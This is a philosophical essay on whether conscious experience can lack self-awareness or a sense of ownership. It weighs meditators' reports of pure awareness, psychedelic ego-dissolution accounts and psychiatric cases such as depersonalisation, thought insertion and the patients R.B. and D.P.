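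People can also score fairly high on the inventory without completely losing their sense of self. *Group VR experiences can produce ego attenuation and connectedness comparable to psychedelics* reports an average score of 40 out of 100 among people who took part in a drug-free group virtual-reality session. Many brain-imaging studies used a single statement instead, such as "I experienced a disintegration of my self or ego". Millière objects in *Looking for the Self* that participants may understand "self" and "ego" in very different ways.

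### A survey of "pure awareness"

Metzinger is looking for the simplest form of conscious experience, which he calls *minimal phenomenal experience*, a term from Jennifer Windt. His working hypothesis, in *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), is that it includes no sense of self or time and no spatial frame of reference. He starts from reports by people who say they have been aware of awareness itself.

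In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) asked meditators to pick one experience of "pure awareness" and answer 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. They received 3,627 responses in five languages and could use 1,403. The median age was 52, about three-quarters of these people meditated regularly, and Vipassana and Zen were the most common techniques. Questions about well-being and relaxation received the highest ratings.

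Gamma and Metzinger then looked for groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. They settled on twelve groups, which together account for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. One group, which they call "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness", includes questions about whether the experience was like a void and whether the boundary between oneself and one's surroundings dissolved. It also includes "Was there a sense of self?", which has a negative sign because people who reported more emptiness tended to report less sense of self. The link was moderate (−0.37, where −1 would be very strong).

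Questions about thoughts, memories and plans mostly fell into a different group, and questions about feeling one's body or moving through space mostly fell into another. So when meditators report less sense of self, they don't seem to mean just that they weren't thinking or couldn't feel their bodies. This is only a hint, because the groups overlap and Gamma and Metzinger chose the number of groups partly on conceptual grounds.

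The answers are also fairly rough. Only about half of the respondents gave ratings within ten points of each other to two almost identical questions about whether the experience had a non-visual "radiance". A rating of 0 for "Was there a sense of self?" could also mean different things to different people, just as the word "ego" could in the drug surveys.

In one question, meditators are asked whether the experience seemed to be a "pure knowing" that was aware only of itself and in which they played no part. Those who say yes are endorsing something very close to a non-egological view. But an awareness that knows itself still has immediate self-awareness. If these meditators are right, they were still aware of the experience after losing awareness of a subject.

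Critics doubt that meditators are the best source of evidence. Losoncz, in *Is Meditation the Royal Road That Leads to Pure Consciousness?*, questions Metzinger's reliance on them. Coseru points out that many have these experiences on retreats where people already believe that consciousness is ultimately undivided, so doctrine may influence their descriptions. Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026), in *Meditation and Self-Awareness*, agree with Metzinger in rejecting the thesis that all consciousness includes awareness of an "I". But they accept evidence only from meditation that is secular and unintentional, which they distinguish from suggestion and trance. In Gamma and Metzinger's sample, 23 per cent were Buddhists and 46 per cent called themselves spiritual but not religious.

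Gauvry (2026), in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences (MPE)*, tests Metzinger's model against hemispherotomy, surgery that disconnects one half of the brain from the other. Nobody can ask a disconnected hemisphere what it experiences, so a method that starts from reports is hard to apply to it. Metzinger answers his critics in the same journal issue. In their *Editorial*, Lang and Viertbauer (2026) write that his detailed reply makes his positions more precise. A more precise concept of minimal experience would help researchers decide what to look for, but it can't show whether a meditator had such an experience or had learned to describe her experience that way.

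### Letheby against Billon and Kriegel

Letheby uses reports from drug users, who are less likely than meditators to have trained for years to lose the self. He argues against a principle that Alexandre Billon and Uriah Kriegel defended in 2015, that a mental state is conscious only if the person who has it experiences it as hers. Apple juice and a banana smoothie taste different, but on their view someone who drinks both experiences both tastes as her own. This sense of ownership is close to what Guillot calls mineness.

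Some psychiatric patients deny that certain mental states are theirs. Billon and Kriegel suggest that, for some of these patients, the states aren't conscious either. They rely on Ned Block's distinction between a state that feels like something and a state whose information is available for speech and action. If information can be available in this way without the state feeling like anything, a patient could describe a state that didn't feel like anything to her. Some patients do compare themselves to zombies or say that they feel things only mechanically.

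Letheby argues that this defence doesn't work for the drug reports:

1. Billon and Kriegel accept a clear report that a state didn't seem to be the person's own, unless there is some reason to distrust it.
2. Pollan's report and Strassman's volunteer's are at least as clear as the patients' reports, and both men were mentally healthy and described the experience afterwards, when sober.
3. The reason for thinking that the patients' states weren't conscious was that the patients described them as numb or mechanical.
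4. The drug users describe brilliant light, bliss and terror.
5. So they had conscious experiences that they didn't experience as theirs.

Billon and Kriegel could say that the users lost consciousness at the peak and remember only entering and leaving that state. This doesn't fit the volunteer's memory of the light. It fits reports of a void better, but Letheby replies that losing all the usual contents of experience is not the same as losing consciousness, unless one assumes that consciousness requires them. The user who reported a void also remembers bliss, which is hard to reconcile with a blackout.

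A defender of the principle could treat the reports as Hume treated miracles, and say that the evidence for the principle will always outweigh the evidence for an exception. That evidence would have to be very strong. Letheby suspects that many people believe the principle because they can't imagine an experience that happens to nobody, and that this inability may reflect only what their own experiences have been like.

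He also cites studies in which ego dissolution was associated with disruption of the default mode network, a set of brain regions linked to processing information about oneself. He takes this as evidence that users aren't just making up their accounts afterwards. That seems right, but the finding doesn't show how much of their sense of self they lost, because a person who only stopped thinking about herself might show a similar change.

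### Could even for-me-ness disappear?

Defenders of a minimal self can give up mineness and still hold that every experience has for-me-ness. Letheby answers them with a dilemma. If for-me-ness makes a difference to what an experience is like, then it could be missing, and it is hard to imagine a clearer description of its absence than Pollan's. It seems that no report could ever count against the view if even his terror is said to have for-me-ness, and Pereira makes the same complaint in the case of absorbed musicians. If instead for-me-ness makes no such difference, and consists only in the terror having occurred in Pollan and not in someone else, then an experience could have it without any self-consciousness. Zahavi and Kriegel explicitly say that they mean more than this.

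Zahavi finds it odd to suggest that a person's special access to her own experiences makes no felt difference, because being nauseous feels nothing like watching someone else be nauseous. Letheby has a good reply. The two experiences differ because one is of a churning stomach and the other is of a contorted face, and this doesn't show that the nausea has a further quality of being given to somebody.

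The dilemma works against anyone who thinks for-me-ness is a sense of self. It works less well against for-me-ness in Guillot's sense, which is only the awareness someone has of an experience by having it. Pollan says there was no "I" and no point of reference, but he doesn't say he was unaware of the terror. Letheby could answer that the terror just happened, and that feeling it didn't involve any awareness *of* it. But the same question arises about a cramp in the foot, and nothing in Pollan's report helps to answer it.

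Letheby also suggests that there are no subjects. He thinks the brain represents someone to whom experiences happen because this helps it predict and control things, and that people mistake the representation for a fact. The drug reports provide little support for this. Letheby accepts that experiences occur in living organisms, and a philosopher like Tugendhat, who thinks "I" refers to a human being, would say that Pollan existed throughout, whether or not he was aware of it.

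### Coseru's dilemma

Coseru thinks an experience keeps a subjective dimension even when the sense of self seems to have gone. In his view, states like pure awareness and ego dissolution either have some subjective character, which philosophers then have to identify, or have none, in which case there is nothing it is like to be in them. He thinks the second option is tempting only if an experience gets its whole character from the objects it presents. If it doesn't, a meditator could stop being aware of any object and still have an experience with a subjective character.

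To explain what would be left if the sense of self disappeared, Coseru quotes the Canadian philosopher Bernard Lonergan, who compared a conscious subject to a spectator at a parade. Spectators are present to themselves just by watching the parade, without having to join it. For Coseru, every experience is aware of itself and is *for* someone, though it need not be *of* someone.

The claim that experience remains aware of itself fits what many meditators say, and perhaps what Sullivan said about his accident. But Sullivan's "something" had no "I" as its subject, so it is harder to see why he must have felt it as being *for* someone. Coseru argues that unless experience is for someone, nothing would mark it as occurring in one stream of consciousness rather than another. Yet an experience could belong to Sullivan through its connection to his brain and his later memories, even if nothing in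 it marked it as his.

Coseru also draws on a Buddhist debate about *cessation* (*nirodha-samāpatti*), a meditative state in which all mental activity supposedly stops. A monk in this state looks dead, except that his body stays warm. Buddhists disagreed about how he could become conscious again. Some thought that his last conscious moment before cessation could cause the first one after it, and others thought that his living body could cause it. Philosophers of the Yogācāra school concluded that a hidden "storehouse" consciousness must continue throughout. Coseru agrees that something must continue, because otherwise the monk couldn't recognise afterwards that cessation had happened, or that it had happened to him.

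This doesn't seem to follow. A patient who wakes from a general anaesthetic can work out from the clock that she was unconscious for two hours. To do this, she needs a body that survived the operation and some memories from before it, but she doesn't need to have been aware of anything in between.

Coseru adds that some patients emerging from a coma may be minimally self-aware before they can respond to any test. This possibility is a reason not to conclude that unresponsive patients lack self-awareness, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

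### Reporting an episode without a self

Suppose the woman takes 5-MeO-DMT and says afterwards, "I was conscious, but I wasn't there." Fink (2020) explains in *Look who's talking!* why such reports can look self-refuting. The woman denies that she was there, but by reporting the episode in the first person, she presents herself as its witness.

Distinguishing existing from being aware of oneself resolves part of the puzzle. Someone can say "I was unconscious for two hours" without contradicting herself, because "I" refers to the speaker, who existed during those hours although she wasn't aware of it. In the same way, "I had an experience with no sense of self" could be true.

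It is harder to explain how she could know this. Nobody else can tell the woman what her experience was like, so she has to rely on memory. And perhaps she can remember an experience as her own only if she was aware of herself at the time. In *Selfless Memories* (2022), Raphaël Millière and Albert Newen reject this claim, arguing that it rests on doubtful assumptions about how people remember events. A person may represent herself when she remembers an event even if she didn't represent herself during it. For example, people who remember a scene as if watching themselves from across the room add a view of themselves that they didn't have at the time. And if the only experiences the woman can remember from the inside are her own, she can take the memory to be hers even if it doesn't represent her.

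So a report of an episode without a sense of self can be both sincere and true. But if memory can add a sense of self to an experience, it can also leave one out. After an experience as overwhelming as Pollan's, a person might well remember the terror but forget a faint awareness that it was their own. Sartre's memory of being absorbed in a book may have left out self-awareness in the same way.

Fink finds that three features recur in these reports: a feeling of self was missing, the person can think about its absence, and the episode differed noticeably from what came before and after. The difference is a problem for anyone who thinks that ordinary experience never includes a feeling of self, because its absence would then be unremarkable. But it gives Zahavi less support than one might expect, because a person who suddenly couldn't feel her body, tell where she was or think about her life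 would notice a great difference even if she had never had any for-me-ness to lose.

Fink thinks that a report of losing the self seems self-refuting only if we assume that the feeling of self is tied to the mechanisms that let a person refer to herself, and that there is only one such feeling. If either assumption is false, someone could lose a feeling of self and still report it. Fink concludes, however, that the felt self most likely expands instead of disappearing. A self that seemed to include everything would have nothing to contrast with, so the person might describe this as having no self.

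Fink's account fits Pollan's remark that he was "expanding to become all that there was", and it would explain why so many people report unity along with a loss of self. Letheby asks why Pollan would then deny that there was a thinker, but admits that it is hard to choose between the two readings. Fink's account seems to fit the user whose senses shut off completely less well, since hardly anything was left for a self to expand into. Perhaps the explanation differs from case to case, although Fink argues that at most one is likely to be right.

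### Which kind of separation the reports could support

The reports are most relevant to whether immediate self-awareness and self-attribution can occur without each other. Many meditators describe being aware of an experience without thinking "I", which supports the claim that this is possible. The reports could also show that experience can continue without either, as Letheby believes, but only if people are right that they lost every kind of immediate self-awareness. Neither questionnaire clearly separates that loss from other losses.

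There are even hints of "I"-thoughts without immediate self-awareness. Fink quotes a seventeen-year-old who took 5-MeO-DMT, felt that he "wasn't anything anymore" and thought he was dead. To think "I'm dead" is to think about oneself as oneself. Pollan's question about death also seems to have been about his own death. If both were right that no sense of self remained, they had "I"-thoughts without one. But it is at least as likely that some sense of self remained, or that they had these thoughts as it was fading or returning.

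The meditators' reports also give some support to the claim that the two kinds of awareness have different objects. If "pure awareness" is awareness only of itself, it isn't awareness of the person the meditator later calls "I". This would show that immediate self-awareness can lack a subject, but the woman's awareness of her cramp might still include one.

"I"-thoughts may still depend on immediate self-awareness in some way. Everyone who gave these reports had been able to think "I" for years, and they may have needed immediate self-awareness to acquire that ability. Similarly, a cyclist who can ride for a few seconds with her eyes shut may still have needed to see in order to learn.

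## What patients report when experiences do not seem to be theirs

Some illnesses and injuries seem to have a narrower effect than psychedelic drugs, which can change nearly everything in a person's experience at once. The patient still feels, thinks, remembers and sees, but says that a pain, thought or memory doesn't seem to be hers. Philosophers have used such reports to argue that people can have an experience without mineness, Guillot's term for the awareness of an experience as one's own.

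### Pain that feels like somebody else's

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their experiences, bodies and actions. In 1898, the French psychologist Pierre Janet and the neurologist Fulgence Raymond published the case of a patient who said it was "as if it was not me walking". Another patient described seeing life as if it were a film in a cinema, and asked, "Who is watching the film?"

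Guillot also quotes someone who feels so detached from a pain that it seems to be "somebody else's pain". She takes the sentence from the paper that introduced the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, so it may be a statement that patients rated rather than something a patient volunteered. Either way, it can only be a comparison, because nobody has felt another person's pain.

Some people with Cotard's delusion go further and say that they are dead or don't exist. Alexandre Billon has collected cases in which such patients avoid the word "I" and call themselves "he", "she", "it" or a nickname such as "Madam Zero".

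Guillot suggests that both groups keep for-me-ness, because a patient can still report her pain directly, as nobody else could. But she isn't aware of the pain as hers, so it lacks mineness. If she also feels that she has died or can't say where she is, she isn't aware of herself either, so it lacks me-ness. Guillot points to the words "as if", since depersonalised patients don't believe that their pains belong to other people. Following Billon, she infers that they have lost an impression they used to have, not a belief.

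The words "as if" in a patient's report suggest that the trouble isn't a false belief, but they don't show that the patient has lost an impression of *ownership*. Someone whose foot has gone to sleep may say it feels like another person's foot because she has lost ordinary feeling in it and gained a strange tingling.

A patient who asks "where am I?" is thinking about herself as herself, just as Perry was when he realised that he was making the mess, so it is also odd to say that she has no awareness of herself. Guillot suggests elsewhere that me-ness and mineness help to explain how people can think such thoughts. If these patients have neither, people can keep thinking "I" without me-ness or mineness, though perhaps nobody could learn to do so without them.

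The patients who avoid "I" seem to be better examples of people who don't attribute experiences to themselves. But the patient who calls herself "Madam Zero" is still using a name for herself, and she presumably doesn't have to find out whose name it is, whereas Anscombe's "A"-users have to check their wrists. In *Experiences without for-me-ness*, Henriksen and Parnas (2019) report that some people with schizophrenia say "one is" or "it thinks", which was Lichtenberg's phrase, but they deny that avoiding "I" is evidence of lost for-me-ness. That seems right, since a person can dislike a word and still have the thought it expresses.

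### One fault or several

Pereira explains depersonalisation without supposing that patients have lost a feeling of mineness. Drawing on work by Franz Knappik, he notes that the symptoms vary widely. Patients report numb emotions, weaker pain, movements that feel mechanical, thoughts that seem to run on their own, flat mental images, bodies that seem the wrong size, and a fragmented sense of time. Some feel detached from themselves while the world looks fairly normal, and for others it is the reverse. If every patient had lost the same feature of all her experiences, the symptoms should be more uniform.

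He proposes that stress or trauma can disrupt several partly independent systems, including those for bodily feeling, emotion, space and memory. When enough of them fail, a patient may describe the result as having lost herself. Pereira quotes Adam Bradley's suggestion that depersonalised people still have emotions, but that their emotions no longer move them to act. Someone might feel joy at seeing a person she loves but not want to go over to them. Noticing this, she may even say that she can't feel joy. Similarly, if the woman with the novel had a cramp that gave her no urge to shift her leg, the cramp might well seem to her to be somebody else's.

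This is a plausible account of many reports, and the variety of symptoms is good evidence against a single fault that affects all experience equally. That variety is weaker evidence against Guillot, because a patient could lose mineness for her pains and keep it for her memories. But if mineness can be present in some experiences and missing from others, we need to know why, and once we do, it is less clear what a separate feeling of mineness would explain.

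Zahavi holds that for-me-ness survives depersonalisation, and that the patients' complaints make sense only because experience normally has it. Pereira, again following Knappik, replies that if for-me-ness can't fail, its failure can't be what goes wrong in depersonalisation. Zahavi can accept this, because he discusses these patients mainly to show that they aren't counterexamples to his view. He still needs another account of what has changed for them, and could adopt Pereira's.

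### Thoughts that belong to someone else

In thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, patients say that a thought in their mind is another person's. One patient, quoted in a 1970 paper, reported looking at a garden when the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into their mind. "He treats my mind like a screen", the patient said. A patient of the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers reported receiving "electrically" the thought of murdering someone called Lissi. A third patient, in an unpublished collection of case histories, was less sure and said that the thought sometimes seemed to be her own, "but I don't get the feeling that it is".

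Guillot thinks that inserted thoughts lack only mineness. The patient is aware of the thought in a way that nobody else is, so it has for-me-ness. The patient also says "I" and "my mind" in the usual way and doesn't complain that their self is missing, so Guillot supposes that the patient is still self-aware.

On the more common account, which Gallagher has defended, these patients have a sense of ownership but no sense of agency. They experience the thought as occurring in their own minds, but not as one they produced. The usual argument is that the patient has first-person access to the thought, so she must have a sense of owning it. Guillot replies that the patient's access shows only for-me-ness, not a sense of ownership. This is a good reply, but it only removes an objection to Guillot's account and doesn't support it.

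Critics of the agency account point out that obsessive thoughts also seem involuntary, yet people don't usually attribute them to someone else. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, Zahavi answers that his earlier proposal had two parts, a missing sense of agency *and* a mistaken attribution to someone else. But the mistaken attribution is what we wanted to explain, and he now considers the proposal too simple. Guillot's account doesn't explain it either. A thought without mineness might seem to belong to nobody, and something more must happen before it seems to belong to someone else, such as the television presenter Eamonn Andrews.

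Lisa Bortolotti suggests instead that patients don't endorse the inserted thoughts. That fits a thought about murder, but it fits the third patient poorly, because she said that her own thoughts "might say the same thing". She also said, "the feeling is that it is somebody else's", which suggests that she had an extra feeling, not just a missing one. The three patients may have had different kinds of experience.

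Some philosophers take thought insertion to show that people can be wrong about whose experience they are having. Liang argues in *Self-as-Subject and Experiential Ownership* that even a person's sense of being the subject of an experience can misrepresent. But a patient who disowns her own thought hasn't mistaken somebody else's thought for hers, which is the error that Shoemaker's definition of immunity rules out.

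### Taking patients seriously without taking them literally

Billon, Thomas Metzinger and Timothy Lane go further than Guillot, arguing that thought insertion is a counterexample to the claim that every conscious experience has for-me-ness. Billon holds that if a patient says a thought isn't his, theorists should accept that the thought isn't subjective.

Henriksen and Parnas object that this confuses taking patients seriously with taking their words literally. They describe a patient who said he had felt depressed for a long time. When asked what he meant, he explained that he constantly wondered why people say hello or shake hands, and why they use the right hand, which exhausted him. He wasn't depressed in the clinical sense. Similarly, a patient who says "this thought is not mine" may not mean what a philosopher means by a loss of ownership. To find out, an interviewer needs to ask for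 examples and know about the rest of the patient's life.

This seems a decisive objection to building a theory on single sentences. But it applies equally to theories that Henriksen and Parnas favour, because "in my mind" needs interpreting as much as "not mine" does.

Zahavi, among others, uses Miri Albahari's distinction between *perspectival* ownership of a thought, which is all he means by for-me-ness, and *personal* ownership, which requires being aware of oneself as the thought's owner. He holds that patients keep perspectival ownership, and Guillot agrees, so the two disagree much less about these patients than their exchange suggests.

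### R.B.'s memories

In 2002 a car hit a 43-year-old engineer, known as R.B., while he was riding his bicycle. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, report that his injuries included head trauma. He could still recall scenes from before the accident at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened. But he said he didn't "own" the memories. He remembered being at the beach with his family as a child "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation".

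The loss of ownership was selective. R.B. felt that the fact of his MIT degree was his own, but his memories of studying there did not feel like his. Memories of events after the accident felt normal. He wasn't sad about being unable to walk, because it seemed to him that he was learning to walk for the first time. The sense of ownership came back over about eight months, one memory at a time and in no order he could make out.

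Klein and Nichols conclude that a person can remember an event without having the sense that it happened to them. They suggest that R.B.'s memories lacked the special kind of self-representation that Perry needed in the supermarket.

In *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, Roache doubts that R.B.'s memories were normal apart from lacking mineness. R.B. said that recalling his student days "has the feeling of imagining", so the scenes may not have felt like memories at all. When he said that the beach scene "was not my memory", he may have been stressing "memory" rather than "my". Roache adds that an unfamiliar extra feeling would explain R.B.'s reports just as well as a missing feeling would.

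Klein's reply, *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (2016), quotes more of the transcripts, which run to over twenty pages. In them, R.B. says that the scenes are like a film about him that he didn't make, and that he doesn't feel he was there. Klein also argues that Roache would have to explain how a huge number of imaginings turned into memories within months. But Roache claims only that they felt like imaginings, not that they were, and a feeling can return.

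Klein has also moved closer to Roache's view than he acknowledges. He now holds that a scene feels like a memory only if it also feels like one's own. If so, anyone who lost that feeling of ownership would also stop feeling that they were remembering, and we can't tell from R.B.'s words which loss came first. R.B.'s descriptions also aren't always consistent. He told Klein that he was remembering "scenes, not facts", but also that his memories "feel like facts I know".

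R.B.'s loss concerned past experiences, so his case is more relevant to how people recognise those as their own. He never doubted that he was the one now picturing the beach, so he isn't an example of someone whose present experience doesn't seem to be his. Most of us go straight from remembering a scene to thinking "I was there", but R.B. had to infer it from what else he knew about his life. Guillot would predict this, since she thinks a sense of ownership normally makes such inferences unnecessary, but we would also expect it if the accident had merely disrupted a habit of thinking "I".

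### D.P.'s second step

In 2008, Roland Zahn and his colleagues described a patient called D.P. On a long flight he had an attack in which his heart raced, he was short of breath and he feared he would suffocate. Afterwards he complained of "double visions". As Henriksen and Parnas recount, he saw objects normally, not doubled, but didn't immediately recognise that he was the one seeing them, and he "needed a second step" to become aware of this. He had no such trouble with his own body or actions.

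The doctors found no other psychiatric symptoms, and a structured interview didn't lead to a specific diagnosis. Brain scans showed abnormally low metabolism in several regions, including part of the temporal lobe. Antidepressants and antipsychotics didn't help, and neither did treatment in a pressure chamber, which the doctors tried because he had recently been diving.

Lane argues that the patient D.P. had a first-person perspective on what he saw but no sense that the seeing was his, and that other people ordinarily take the second step, recognizing the experience as their own, too. Henriksen and Parnas answer that the seeing still appeared to D.P. as it appeared to nobody else, and that his difficulty distressed him enough that he sought help. They conclude that his for-me-ness was present but disturbed, because it no longer led automatically to the thought that he was seeing something.

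If for-me-ness is only the special way an experience appears to the person who has it, it is hard to see how D.P.'s was disturbed. He saw the objects, and nobody else had his experience of them. It would be simpler to say that his for-me-ness was normal and that he had become slow to attribute experiences to himself.

D.P. presents a puzzle for philosophers such as Schear, who think that ordinary seeing includes no awareness of oneself. If D.P. had no such awareness to lose, it is unclear what change he noticed. Schear could reply that D.P. noticed a delay. Most people can think "I see a cup" as soon as the question comes up, and D.P. couldn't. The delay would not show that his earlier seeing had included self-awareness, just as a refrigerator light that starts coming on a second late doesn't show that it used to be on while the door was shut.

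### Who stops attributing experiences to themselves?

D.P.'s case comes closest to showing awareness without self-attribution, since he apparently saw an object before he took himself to be seeing it. But many philosophers already think this happens whenever someone is absorbed in a book. The new finding in his case is that self-attribution can become difficult for one kind of experience and remain easy for others. Rosenthal can still say that D.P. had an unconscious thought that he was seeing the object, and that only the conscious thought came late.

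Most of the other patients still attribute experiences to themselves. The patient at the window says that Andrews's thoughts come into "my mind", and R.B. says that his memories "must be mine". Their reports, if accurate, better support a different claim, that people can attribute an experience to themselves without *feeling* that it is theirs. This counts against the idea that every "I"-thought expresses a feeling of ownership. It doesn't show that anyone can think "I" without any immediate self-awareness, because all these patients may still have been immediately aware of their experiences.

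### Better questions for patients

Much of this evidence consists of a few sentences that philosophers have taken from psychiatric books and papers, some more than a century old. The reports on R.B. and D.P. are single-case studies, and Klein's published extracts include words that he inserted after discussions with R.B. Interviewers could improve the evidence by letting patients describe their experiences before offering them words such as "mine", and by publishing the whole conversation.

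Asking separate questions about each experience would also help. Researchers could ask a depersonalised patient how much a pain hurts, whether she wants it to stop, whose she takes it to be, and whether something seems to be missing or something strange added. They could then compare her answers with those of people who are emotionally numb after a trauma but don't feel detached from themselves. If only the depersonalised patients said that their pains seemed not to be theirs, emotional numbness alone couldn't be the explanation. If a patient recovers as R.B. did, researchers could ask these questions about the same memories before and after the feeling of ownership returns.

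Researchers could also run tests that don't rely on descriptions, such as timing how quickly a patient like D.P. answers "Is there a cup?" and "Do you see a cup?" If he needs a second step, the second answer should lag behind the first by more than it does in healthy people. There should be no such extra lag when he answers questions about touches on his hand. This result would show that self-attribution had become slower for sight alone, but not whether he had lost a feeling of mineness or only the habit of thinking "I see".
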